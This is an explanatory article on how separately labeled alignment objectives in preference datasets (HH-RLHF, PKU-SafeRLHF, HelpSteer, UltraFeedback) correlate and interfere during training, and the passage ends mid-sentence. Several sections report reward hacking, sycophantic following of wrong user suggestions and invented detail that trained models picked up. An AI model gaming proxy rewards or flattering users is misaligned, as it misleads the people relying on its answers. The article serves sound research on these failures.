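# Detecting unintended correlations between separately labeled alignment objectives

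## What separately labeled objectives are and why their labels correlate

Developers of AI chat assistants want one model to help its users, tell the truth, avoid harm and treat groups of people fairly. Getting a model to behave as intended is called alignment. Much of this work involves training the model on ratings, which people or other models produce by comparing its responses. Many developers collect separate ratings, or labels, for each property. A property with its own labels is an *objective*, which a developer can in principle train on alone or weight more or less heavily.

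Two objectives can be labeled separately and still have correlated labels. If raters favor longer responses when judging both honesty and helpfulness, a model trained on the honesty labels learns something about length, and its helpfulness may change as well. Researchers who study unintended correlations try to find such links and work out which ones matter once training begins.

Labeling objectives separately can improve agreement between raters. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who judged helpfulness and safety separately agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave one overall preference. Agreement doesn't guarantee that the labels are independent, though, because two raters who both favor long answers will also agree.

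### Preference pairs and reward models

The usual unit of data is the *preference pair*, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a label marking which is better on a stated objective. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong et al., 2024) includes a pair whose prompt asks how to bribe a government official without leaving evidence. Response A recommends an intermediary and a disguised payment. The raters preferred Response B, which warns that bribery is illegal and suggests seeing an attorney.

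A *reward model* learns from many such pairs to give any response a single number, written r(x, y) for response y to prompt x. It is normally a language model with a scoring layer on top. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two scores into the probability that raters prefer the first response:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

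Here y_w is the response that won and y_l the one that lost. Training minimizes the average over all pairs of the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives B a score of 1.5 and A a score of 0.3. The difference is 1.2, so the predicted probability that raters prefer B is 0.77, and the loss is −log 0.77, or about 0.26. If the raters had chosen A, the same scores would have given a loss of 1.46, and training would have pushed the two scores toward the opposite order. Once the reward model is good enough, developers use its scores to train a second model, the *policy*, to write responses that score highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

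The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to both scores doesn't change it (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025, *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*). A topic that raises both scores equally therefore has no effect on the loss. Topic can still matter by changing how much some other difference between the responses counts. For example, brevity is worth more in a summary than in a short story.

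The loss also contains no information about why B won. B refuses to help with a crime, but it is also shorter than A, opens with a warning and mentions a lawyer. If any of these properties also tends to distinguish the winners in other pairs, a reward model can lower its loss by rewarding that property. A *shared feature* is a measurable property of this kind that predicts the labels of two or more objectives.

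### Three ways of separating objectives

Anthropic's HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless") data use different pairs of responses for each objective. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers converse with language models and choose between two responses at every turn. For the helpful part, the workers asked for help with a task and picked the more helpful and honest response. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke bad behavior (called red-teaming) and picked the more *harmful* response, so reversing the choice gives a harmlessness label. The workers made about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) reports that, as of October 2026, the dataset had over 28,000 monthly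 downloads on Hugging Face and developers had trained more than 501 public reward models on it.

No pair in the original HH-RLHF data carries both labels, so researchers can't correlate the labels directly. They can instead train a reward model mainly on pairs labeled for one objective and test it on pairs labeled for the other. Bai and colleagues found that such models did much worse than chance on the other objective, meaning they tended to favor the response that raters had marked down. This suggests a negative relation between the two objectives, but the result also reflects any mistakes the models made on prompts unlike those they were trained on.

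PKU-SafeRLHF, from Peking University, has two labels for each pair of responses. Raters chose the more helpful response and, separately, the less harmful one. For the bribery pair, they chose B both times. The labels differ on another pair that Ji and colleagues print, where the prompt asks how to hack a government database. Both responses recommend deceptive emails. Raters found the longer, more detailed one more helpful and the other less harmful. The harmlessness label marks only the safer of the two responses, and here neither is safe, which is common in the dataset. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check 43,452 of its pairs, and the model classified 82.2% of the preferred responses as unsafe.

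When each pair of responses is labeled for two objectives, disagreements are easy to count. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) use the *conflict rate*, the share of pairs, excluding ties, on which two objectives favor different responses. They computed it for HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, two datasets that score each response on several scales. Human raters scored HelpSteer, and GPT-4 scored UltraFeedback. If the order of the two responses is random, a conflict rate of c corresponds to a correlation of 1 − 2c between the two labels, shown in the last column here.

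| Objective paired with helpfulness | Dataset | Conflict rate | Implied label correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | HelpSteer | 0.027 | 0.95 |
| Coherence | HelpSteer | 0.067 | 0.87 |
| Complexity | HelpSteer | 0.202 | 0.60 |
| Verbosity | HelpSteer | 0.226 | 0.55 |
| Instruction-following | UltraFeedback | 0.164 | 0.67 |
| Honesty | UltraFeedback | 0.181 | 0.64 |
| Truthfulness | UltraFeedback | 0.192 | 0.62 |

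In HelpSteer, correctness and helpfulness are almost the same label. The verbosity row shows that the sign of a correlation depends on which end of a scale a developer calls good. Tsoi and Dönmez also trained models to be concise, and reversing the verbosity label changes the conflict rate to 0.774.

In the third arrangement, each objective has its own dataset. *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2026) takes helpfulness from Alpaca (instructions with model-written answers), harmlessness from BeaverTails (question-answer pairs covering 14 kinds of harm), and honesty from TruthfulQA (817 questions with correct and incorrect answers). *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) spreads its objectives over ten preference datasets. Using existing datasets is convenient, but the format, topics and author of the text then change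 along with the objective. A difference between "honesty training" and "helpfulness training" may only reflect the difference between quiz questions and task instructions.

### Correlation, entanglement and spurious features

*Label correlation* is a statistical association between the labels or scores of two objectives on the same texts, and it exists before anyone trains a model on them. *Entanglement* is a change in one objective caused by training a model on another or by steering the model (altering its internal activity while it runs), so detecting it takes an experiment.

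The correlation between two objectives' scores can be a poor predictor of how training will change them. In Tsoi and Dönmez's UltraFeedback experiments, helpfulness and honesty scores correlated at 0.85 on the starting model's responses, which would suggest that the two can improve together. But every model they trained on both objectives scored lower on honesty than the starting model. Much of the drop seems to come from the trained models' long, repetitive text, which the starting model's responses gave little reason to expect.

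Some correlation between the labels should exist. If a response tells a patient that doubling the dose of a heart drug is safe when it could kill them, raters should mark it as both dishonest and harmful. The dangerous falsehood is a *legitimate* shared feature, and removing the correlation it creates would make the labels worse. A *spurious* feature predicts a label in the data but isn't part of what the label is meant to capture. For example, length is spurious if raters call a response more honest merely because it is long.

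The same feature can be legitimate evidence for one objective and spurious for another. Ji and colleagues told their raters to count a refusal with an explanation and safety advice as more helpful than a bare "Sorry, I can't help you", and to prefer the shorter of two responses that carry the same information. Length is thus partly legitimate evidence about helpfulness in PKU-SafeRLHF, sometimes favoring the longer response and sometimes the shorter one. The safety guidelines treat safety as independent of how informative a response is, so length itself should not affect the safety label. A correlation coefficient cannot show whether a feature is legitimate or spurious. That requires comparing the feature with the objective's definition, which often gives little detail. Bai and colleagues, for example, largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about "helpful" and "harmful".

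### Where the correlations come from

Labels for two objectives can correlate because the objectives partly overlap in meaning. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful and that they should reward only responses that were both helpful and honest, so the helpfulness label in HH-RLHF partly measures honesty by design. Categories within one objective can also overlap. Among the 19 harm categories of PKU-SafeRLHF, "economic crime" and "white-collar crime" correlate at 0.55. The first definition covers tax evasion and money laundering, and the second covers embezzlement and insider trading, so raters are unlikely to keep the two categories separate.

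Labels for objectives with clear, separate definitions can still correlate because of facts about the world. The PKU-SafeRLHF guidelines give the example of a question about making a bomb, where a more accurate and informative answer is less safe. This produces a negative correlation even when raters make no mistakes. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the milder example of completeness and brevity. Complete answers usually need to be long, so few responses are both complete and brief.

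Raters' habits can make separate labels correlate. Bai and colleagues noticed that crowdworkers often preferred responses with broken web links. A link makes a response look well sourced, so a rater who never clicks on it may score the response higher on both honesty and helpfulness. A more general habit is the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression raises or lowers the scores on separate criteria.

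Raters have a lot of room for such habits. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, had GPT-4o judge response pairs from the harmless part of HH-RLHF against 21 written principles. When at least one principle favored a response and none opposed it, human raters still preferred the other response 28.9% of the time. Some of these disagreements must be errors by GPT-4o, so the figure is better read as a rough sign of raters' latitude than as a rate of bad labels.

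**Choice of prompts.** Labels based on the same two definitions can correlate differently on different prompts. Accuracy and safety conflict on requests for bomb instructions but are mostly unrelated on requests for a soup recipe. Models wrote 77.6% of the prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF and were instructed to violate a safety guideline, so the dataset contains many questions for which a good answer would be dangerous. In HH-RLHF, the prompts differ between the objectives, and the difference grows over a conversation because each chosen response becomes part of the next prompt. The helpful dialogues therefore drift toward better behavior and the red-team dialogues toward worse.

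Labels can correlate because of which models wrote the responses. Suppose every pair has one response from each of two models, and one model is more accurate, more polite and wordier than the other. Accuracy, politeness and length will then favor the same response nearly every time, even if only the choice of models connects them. For HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues began with a simple prompted-style model and later switched to improved ones, which account for about 74,000 helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 harmlessness comparisons. Any quirk of the improved models' style therefore occurs mostly in the helpfulness data.

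**Selection of pairs.** Researchers rarely use every pair in a dataset, and their selection affects how the labels correlate. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) kept only the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs in which the more helpful response was the less safe one and the two responses differed in severity of harm. The labels therefore oppose each other in all 3,552 remaining examples. This suited the paper's purpose of testing on hard cases, but the correlation of −1 in that subset is a product of the filter. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* kept only pairs in which the preferred response was safe and the rejected one was unsafe, which left 11.8% of 92,840 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF.

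Milder filters are routine. Bai and colleagues dropped comparisons where crowdworkers expressed only the weakest preference, and *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025) excluded pairs with equal scores for correctness or verbosity when preparing HelpSteer. These filters remove close calls, so a correlation measured on the remaining pairs may not hold for the removed ones.

### Partial correlation, with response length as the example

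Suppose raters score many responses for honesty and for helpfulness. Standardize both scores and the response length, so that each has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Let honesty load 0.6 on length, meaning that a response one standard deviation longer scores on average 0.6 standard deviations higher, and let helpfulness load 0.5. The two scores share nothing else. Their correlation is then the product of the loadings:

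$$0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.30$$

An analyst who saw only the two columns of scores might conclude that honest responses tend to be helpful. The *partial correlation* shows what remains once length is held constant. For scores X and Y and a third variable Z, it is

$$r_{XY\cdot Z} = \frac{r_{XY} - r_{XZ}\,r_{YZ}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{XZ}^2)(1-r_{YZ}^2)}}$$

With these numbers, the numerator is 0.30 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0, so the partial correlation is zero and length accounts for the whole association.

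That clean result requires that length itself is what the raters respond to. More plausibly they respond to something like thoroughness, for which a word count is a stand-in. Let thoroughness now have the loadings of 0.6 and 0.5, and let length measure it with a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80% of the variation in length reflects thoroughness and the rest is noise. Each correlation with length shrinks by a factor of √0.8, or 0.894, to 0.537 and 0.447. The correlation between the two scores is still 0.30, and the formula gives

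$$\frac{0.30 - 0.537 \times 0.447}{\sqrt{(1-0.288)(1-0.200)}} = \frac{0.06}{0.755} \approx 0.08$$

A partial correlation of 0.08 remains even though the objectives share only thoroughness. More data will not remove it. With 10,000 responses, the standard error is about 0.01, so the remaining correlation looks highly significant, and an analyst could easily mistake it for a real overlap between honesty and helpfulness.

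The arithmetic also works in reverse, to check claims that one feature explains an entire correlation. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar report a correlation of 0.63 between truthfulness and instruction-following scores in UltraFeedback. A single feature with equal loadings would have to correlate at about 0.79 with both scores to produce all of it, since 0.79 squared is roughly 0.63. Word count is unlikely to correlate that strongly with both.

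Holding the wrong variable constant can also create a correlation. If two unrelated scores both contribute to an overall quality rating, and each correlates with it at 0.6, then controlling for the rating gives the scores a partial correlation of (0 − 0.36)/0.64, or −0.56. Among responses with the same overall rating, those that score low on one objective tend to make up for it with a high score on the other.

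## What theory says about training on correlated objectives

A correlation between two sets of labels describes existing text, but during training the policy generates new responses, which change as it learns. A theory therefore has to connect the correlation to that change. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive such a connection, which they call a *local covariance law*. When a policy trains on a weighted sum of rewards, a small step improves an objective if its reward has positive covariance with the sum, and worsens it if the covariance is negative. Covariance is the correlation between two quantities multiplied by both standard deviations, so it has the same sign as the correlation but also depends on how much each quantity varies.

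### Deriving the law

Let r_m(x, y) be the reward for objective m when the policy gives response y to prompt x, and let λ_m be the weight on that objective. The combined score is

$$s(x,y) = \sum_m \lambda_m\, r_m(x,y)$$

A training step should raise the average score without changing the policy too much. Lu and Jiang therefore take the new policy p⁺ to be the distribution q that maximizes the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy p:

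$$p^+ = \arg\max_q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{q}[s] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \Big\}$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The number η is the step size, and a small η makes the penalty heavy. The solution multiplies the probability of each response by the exponential of its score:

$$p^+(y\mid x) = \frac{p(y\mid x)\, e^{\eta s(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

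Z(x) is the average of the exponentials, which makes the new probabilities add up to one. When η is small, the exponential is close to 1 + ηs and Z(x) is close to 1 + ηs̄, where s̄ is the policy's average score on the prompt. Dividing one by the other gives

$$p^+(y\mid x) \approx p(y\mid x)\,\big[1 + \eta\,(s(x,y) - \bar{s})\big]$$

With η = 0.1, a response that scores one point above the average becomes about 10% more likely than it was, and a response one point below becomes about 10% less likely. To find the effect on objective m, multiply each response's reward by the change in its probability and add up the results:

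$$\Delta r_m \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}_p\big[r_m\,(s-\bar{s})\big] = \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_p(r_m, s)$$

Averaging over prompts completes the law. The error is proportional to η², so it is negligible only for small steps.

Because the combined score is a sum, the covariance splits into parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s) = \sum_j \lambda_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, r_j)$$

One of these parts is the objective's own weight times its variance, which is never negative. The rest come from the other objectives and can be positive or negative.

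### A worked example with two objectives

Suppose the rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness each have variance 1 and correlate at −0.6. With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, the covariance of harmlessness with the combined score is 0.7 × (−0.6) + 0.3 × 1 = −0.12, so training on the combined score lowers harmlessness. With equal weights, the covariance is +0.20 and both rewards rise.

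| Weight on helpfulness | Weight on harmlessness | Covariance of helpfulness with the score | Covariance of harmlessness with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | −0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.52 | −0.12 |
| 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The sign changes at a helpfulness weight of 0.625. Two negatively correlated rewards can therefore both rise, at least at first.

The scale of the rewards matters as much as the weights. If the helpfulness reward had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, equal weights would give harmlessness a covariance with the combined reward of 0.5 × (−1.2) + 0.5 × 1 = −0.10, and harmlessness would fall. Equal weights therefore don't necessarily give the objectives equal influence. For a reward that is either 0 or 1, the variance is largest when the policy earns it half the time. An objective that the policy rarely achieves has low variance,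 which does little to offset any negative covariance with the other objectives.

### Objectives outside the reward

The top row of the table shows the simplest case of entanglement, in which a developer trains on helpfulness alone. Harmlessness has no weight in the score, but its covariance with the score is −0.60, so training lowers it anyway.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the same kind of law from the Price equation in evolutionary biology, which George Price published in 1970. The equation relates the change in a population's average trait to the covariance between the trait and reproductive success. For a language model, the population is the set of possible responses, and reproductive success is the ratio ω of a response's probability after an update to its probability before. For any trait that depends only on the text, such as agreement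 with the user, the change in its average is exactly Cov(ω, trait), whatever the size of the update. Lu and Jiang's law follows if ω is close to 1 + η(s − s̄).

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. The model answered four-option arithmetic questions, and each prompt included an answer suggested by a user. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Across training runs, they varied how often the suggestion was right, and so how strongly agreement with the user correlated with correctness. They measured whether a wrong suggestion changed the model's answer.

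When suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, wrong ones had almost no influence by the end of training. When they were right 75% or 90% of the time, two of the three runs at each level produced a model that followed nearly every wrong suggestion. At 50%, one run in three produced such a model. The covariances summed over training were within 0.016 of the average measured change in every condition.

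That strongly supports the equation as a description of what an update did, but the equation doesn't predict the result in advance, because computing ω requires the probabilities from after the update. Runs with the same suggestion accuracy also had very different results, so the correlation built into the training questions didn't determine the outcome.

### Why the policy's own responses matter

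The covariance in the law is computed over the current policy's responses, weighted by how often the policy writes them. Preference datasets usually contain responses from other models. If the dataset has many long, evasive refusals and the policy never writes one, the correlation they create has no effect on the step, because the step can only change the likelihood of responses the policy already writes.

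The covariance is also computed separately for each prompt and then averaged. A correlation over a whole dataset also reflects differences between prompts. Easy questions tend to get answers that are both accurate and helpful, and hard questions tend to get answers that are neither, so the overall correlation is positive. Among the answers to any single question, the more helpful ones could still be less accurate, and training that increases helpfulness would then reduce accuracy.

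Training on one objective can still change another when their partial correlation, controlling for length, is zero. Training doesn't hold length constant, so the policy moves according to the whole covariance, including any part due to length.

### How the sign can change during training

Each training step changes the distribution of responses, so the covariance has to be recomputed on the new distribution, and it can change a lot. Suppose that on some prompt, 60% of a policy's responses are vague, 35% are detailed and correct, and 5% are full of invented detail. A reward for detail gives them 0, 1 and 2 points respectively. An accuracy reward gives 1 point to the correct responses and 0 to the rest, so average accuracy is 0.35. The two rewards correlate at 0.68, which looks reassuring.

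Training on detail alone changes the mix of responses while the rewards stay fixed. At first, vague responses become less likely and accuracy rises, peaking at 0.50 when vague and invented responses are equally common. After that, most of the gain in detail comes from invention. By the time the step sizes add up to 3, accuracy has fallen to 0.25, and 73% of responses contain invented detail.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version for a method that samples several responses and favors the high-scoring ones by the same exponential rule. The rate at which the true reward changes as selection gets stronger equals the covariance between the true reward and the score among the responses currently selected. The true reward can therefore peak only where that covariance is zero. Under the paper's assumptions, the true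 reward has at most one turning point, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Because it can fall and then rise, a negative correlation at the start is not conclusive either.

Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on math problems with a reward for clarity alone, which the model earned by laying out steps and putting a final answer in a box. Accuracy rose from 0.02 to about 0.48, then fell to 0.13 as the average response grew to almost the maximum length allowed. By contrast, training on accuracy alone raised clarity from 0.03 to 0.89. Covariance is symmetric, so each reward should help the other equally at the very start of training. The asymmetry must have developed later, as the two policies came to write different kinds of responses.

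*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking as optimizing a reward that correlates with the true objective on a base policy's behavior, but leaving the true objective below the base policy's level. In the paper's traffic example, average speed correlated with shorter commutes under ordinary human driving, yet a policy could still do worse than the human drivers on the true reward. The drop in honesty that Tsoi and Dönmez found on UltraFeedback fits the same description.

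A correlation in the original labels is only a warning, because it comes from the wrong responses, often mixes prompts together, and describes at best the first training step. Biologists face the same limit with the Price equation. *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) explains that the equation can't be applied repeatedly to predict later generations, because it tracks average traits and predicting each new generation requires the full distribution.

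### Nine ways of combining rewards

Lu and Jiang tested nine methods of combining objectives to see whether a better method prevents the harm. Five combine the rewards. The simplest of these uses fixed, equal weights, and others adjust the weights during training or treat some objectives as constraints. The other four compute a separate gradient (the direction in which to change the model's parameters) for each objective and then combine the gradients.

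The main experiments used MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems, with rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness. Lu and Jiang trained three small models with each of the nine methods and with COVER, a tenth method they designed. A run counted as *interference* if one objective fell from its peak by more than the noise and more than 15% of its range while another kept improving. Of the 30 runs, 19 showed interference, and accuracy was the objective that fell in all 19.

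Eighteen of those runs were on two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a slightly larger model from the next generation, only fixed equal weights caused interference. Eight of the ten methods improved all three objectives together, and one, PAMA, failed to learn.

A model can lose accuracy to interference and still end up better than it started. With fixed weights, the math accuracy of the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 0.02 to about 0.50, then fell to 0.36. The instruction-tuned version started at 0.48 and finished between 0.38 and 0.46 under every method except PAMA, so training with those methods made it worse at math.

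Some decline could come from the instability of reinforcement learning itself. To check, Lu and Jiang trained the base version on accuracy alone. It lost 0.06 from its peak, compared with 0.14 when trained on all three rewards. Most of the decline therefore came from the other objectives. The similarity between the objectives' gradients was mostly zero or positive, so a developer who looked only for opposing gradients, a standard check in multi-task learning, would probably have missed the problem.

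The rewards in these experiments are crude stand-ins for the objectives they are named after. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the "helpfulness" reward rises with word count up to 150 words, while the "conciseness" reward favors responses shorter than the average of all earlier training responses, so the two conflict by construction. For the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, Lu and Jiang measured harmlessness with a classifier for toxic language, which gave the untrained model 0.999 out of 1 and left almost nothing to improve or damage. Simple rules avoid the errors of a learned reward model, but the results provide little evidence about how often human labels for honesty or harmlessness would interfere.

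### Declines that the covariance misses

On IFEval, the covariance was a partial warning sign. Helpfulness had a negative covariance with the combined score on 42% of training prompts, far more than any other objective, and ended 0.04 below its starting value. On MATH-500, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.36 even though its covariance was negative on fewer than 1% of prompts. On XSum, a summarization dataset, a reward for covering the reference summary had a slightly positive average covariance, but it fell from 0.241 to 0.054 as summaries shrank from 44 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 4.

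Lu and Jiang attribute these misses to the law being local, meaning that it covers a single step, but that can't be the whole explanation. If every step were small enough for the law to hold and every covariance were positive, accuracy would rise at each step and so over the whole run. The idealized step must leave out something that causes the misses. Real steps have a finite size. A network also uses the same parameters for all prompts, so an update that helps on one problem can hurt on another. And the covariances came from training prompts, whereas the accuracy figures came from test problems.

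Soubki and colleagues' results suggest the same thing. When they used the actual change in each response's probability on held-out questions, their sums closely matched the measured change. The covariance arithmetic seems sound, but the assumption that probabilities change in proportion to the score is weaker.

### Raising the weight of a lagging objective

COVER applies the law during training. At each step it computes the covariance between each reward and the weight that the update gives to each response, and it keeps a running average. If the average for an objective falls below a target, COVER raises that objective's weight in the combined score. It never lowers a weight directly, though raising one reduces the others' share. These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on MATH-500, averaged over three runs per setting:

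| Covariance target for accuracy | Final share of weight on accuracy | Final accuracy | Final conciseness | Response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed equal weights) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.959 | 116 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.979 | 106 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.946 | 118 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.863 | 142 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.859 | 189 |

The improvement from 0.358 to 0.435 is the best result, though it came with some loss of conciseness. Final accuracy varied by about 0.04 between runs of the same setting, so the smaller gains at targets of 0.20 and 0.30 may be noise. At targets of 0.20 and above, the covariance never reached the target, and COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step. In that range it worked more like a schedule that steadily shifts weight to accuracy than like a controller.

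There is some evidence that the timing of COVER's weight changes helps. On IFEval, Lu and Jiang compared COVER with a run that held each weight fixed at its average from the COVER run. COVER scored higher on following instructions (0.714 against 0.676) and lower on the word-count reward (0.729 against 0.764). COVER couldn't stop the collapse on XSum, where coverage fell by nearly half within ten steps, before the weights had time to change.

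### Why the base model matters

Larger models showed the same split as the small ones. Accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 for Qwen2.5-7B-Base and from 0.74 to 0.51 for Ministral-8B, but rose from 0.31 to 0.80 for Qwen3-8B-Base.

Lu and Jiang offer a second theoretical explanation for this. They derive conditions under which training on the combined score can't stall far from the best achievable value. These conditions are easier to meet when the policy already gives the best response a fairly high probability and when the gradients from different tokens reinforce each other. A model that starts out closer to good answers should therefore be easier to train. But these quantities take too much computation to calculate for real language models, so the explanation remains untested. It also concerns the combined score, which can rise while the score on one objective falls.

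Response length suggests a simpler possibility. Cutting padding and cutting reasoning both earn the conciseness reward, and models may differ in how much padding they can cut before they start cutting reasoning. On the larger models that lost accuracy, responses shrank to about 100 tokens, which leaves little room to work through a competition problem. Qwen3-8B-Base also shortened its responses, from about 1,900 tokens to 650, but kept improving. In the one run where Qwen3-1.7B-Base showed interference, its responses had shrunk to about 210 tokens.

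Whatever the cause, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B behaved differently even though they were trained on the same problems with the same reward rules. An audit of the training data alone could not have revealed this difference.

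## Audits of labels and texts before any model is trained

An auditor can check a dataset for correlated objectives without training a reward model or a policy. Auditors usually correlate the labels with each other, look for properties of the text that predict the labels, and compare the datasets used for different objectives.

### Correlation tables

When raters have scored every response on several attributes, the simplest audit is to measure how those scores correlate. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) collected such scores for *HelpSteer* because a model trained on overall helpfulness alone can learn to prefer long responses that are no more helpful. The follow-up dataset, HelpSteer2, has 21,362 responses to 10,681 prompts, with at least three people scoring each response from 0 to 4. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports how strongly helpfulness correlates with the other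 attributes in both datasets.

| Correlation with helpfulness | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 |
| Response length in characters | 0.195 | 0.085 |

In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.943, so correctness accounts for 89% of the variance in helpfulness. A developer who gives both equal weight in a reward is close to counting one objective twice.

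Some of that overlap probably comes from the raters. Two raters agreed on helpfulness with a weighted kappa of 0.79 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), and they agreed equally well on correctness. If 0.79 is the reliability of one rating, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.92. If raters' mistakes about helpfulness were unrelated to their mistakes about correctness, the two averages could correlate at no more than about 0.92, even if the two qualities were identical. The reported correlation of 0.943 is slightly higher, which suggests that a rater who overestimated a response's correctness tended to overestimate its helpfulness too. This evidence is weak because the margin is small and kappa is only a rough measure of reliability.

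The two columns are hard to compare because the datasets differ in several ways. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise for correctness to better models, because nearly all HelpSteer2 responses are coherent and ratings therefore depend more on factual accuracy. But HelpSteer had one rater per response, while HelpSteer2 averaged several, which removes noise that would otherwise weaken a correlation. They also interpret the drop for verbosity as a sign that wordiness influenced raters less. However, the prompts also changed from business tasks to ordinary chat, and the average response tripled in length. Any of these changes could have lowered the correlation.

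A correlation near zero doesn't rule out an effect of length. If raters like medium-length answers best, ratings rise with length and then fall, and the two trends can cancel out.

These tables also pool responses to different prompts. The conflict rate for correctness in HelpSteer implied a label correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.85 here, because a conflict rate ignores ties and compares only responses to the same prompt. Comparisons within prompts are more relevant to a reward model trained on pairs.

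In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 score 255,864 responses from 17 models for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. On average, the GPT models scored higher than the others on all four aspects, and larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones. These differences between models would alone make the four scores correlate.

Cui and colleagues guarded against a related problem by including strong and weak models from the same family, so that one family's writing style would appear at several levels of quality. This weakens the link between style and quality but not the links among the four aspects. An auditor could check how much of those links comes from the choice of models by subtracting each model's average from its scores and correlating what remains.

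The links matter for training because Cui and colleagues average the four scores into one reward. A feature that adds half a point to all four scores raises the reward by half a point, four times as much as a feature that adds half a point to only one.

Attributes with familiar names can correlate quite differently in other settings. *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.63 between practicality and safety across 11,892 responses from six models. Correctness correlates only weakly with safety (0.10) and practicality (0.11).

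### The halo effect

A table can't show whether two attributes go together in the responses or only in the raters' minds. One way to find out is to have two groups rate the same texts. In SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written news summaries, three experts and five crowdworkers scored every summary for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that the crowdworkers scored the four criteria almost interchangeably, while the experts distinguished between them. Both groups saw identical summaries, so the difference must come from the raters. The cause could be a halo effect, or the crowdworkers may not have understood the definitions.

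A judge can distinguish between criteria and still score them badly. Haldar and colleagues also tested two language models as judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, giving them one criterion at a time. Both models distinguished between the criteria internally, but their fluency scores agreed with the experts' scores less than expected by chance (−0.42 and −0.11, where 0 is chance). This may be partly because the rubric penalized formatting problems and every summary was in lowercase.

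Correlations can also come from differences between people. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), participants rated how well models performed on attributes such as factuality and safety, and how much each attribute had influenced their choice of model. The two ratings correlated strongly for fluency, factuality and helpfulness, but much less for safety, so an overall preference may contain little information about safety. These correlations use each participant's average ratings, so they also reflect how generously each person rates everything.

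**Residual halo.** Essays with good grammar often do have good arguments, so a high correlation between two criteria isn't evidence of a halo effect by itself. Researchers in educational testing try to remove the real covariation first. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, applied their method to 12 language models scoring 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each model scored five competencies in a single response. The analysis, which Sunkavalli registered before collecting the data, has three steps:

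1. Fit a statistical model, called a many-facet Rasch model, that predicts every score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the competency.
2. Subtract the predicted score from the actual one and standardize the difference, which is called the residual.
3. For each judge, correlate the residuals for every pair of competencies and average the correlations.

Residual halo averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. The raw correlations were higher, at 0.48 to 0.79, so most of the raw association reflected the model's estimate of overall essay quality.

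A simplified example shows why the two figures differ. Suppose each score is the sum of the essay's quality (variance 0.50), the judge's own overall impression of that essay (0.15) and noise specific to the competency (0.35). Two competencies scored by one judge share the first two parts, so they correlate at

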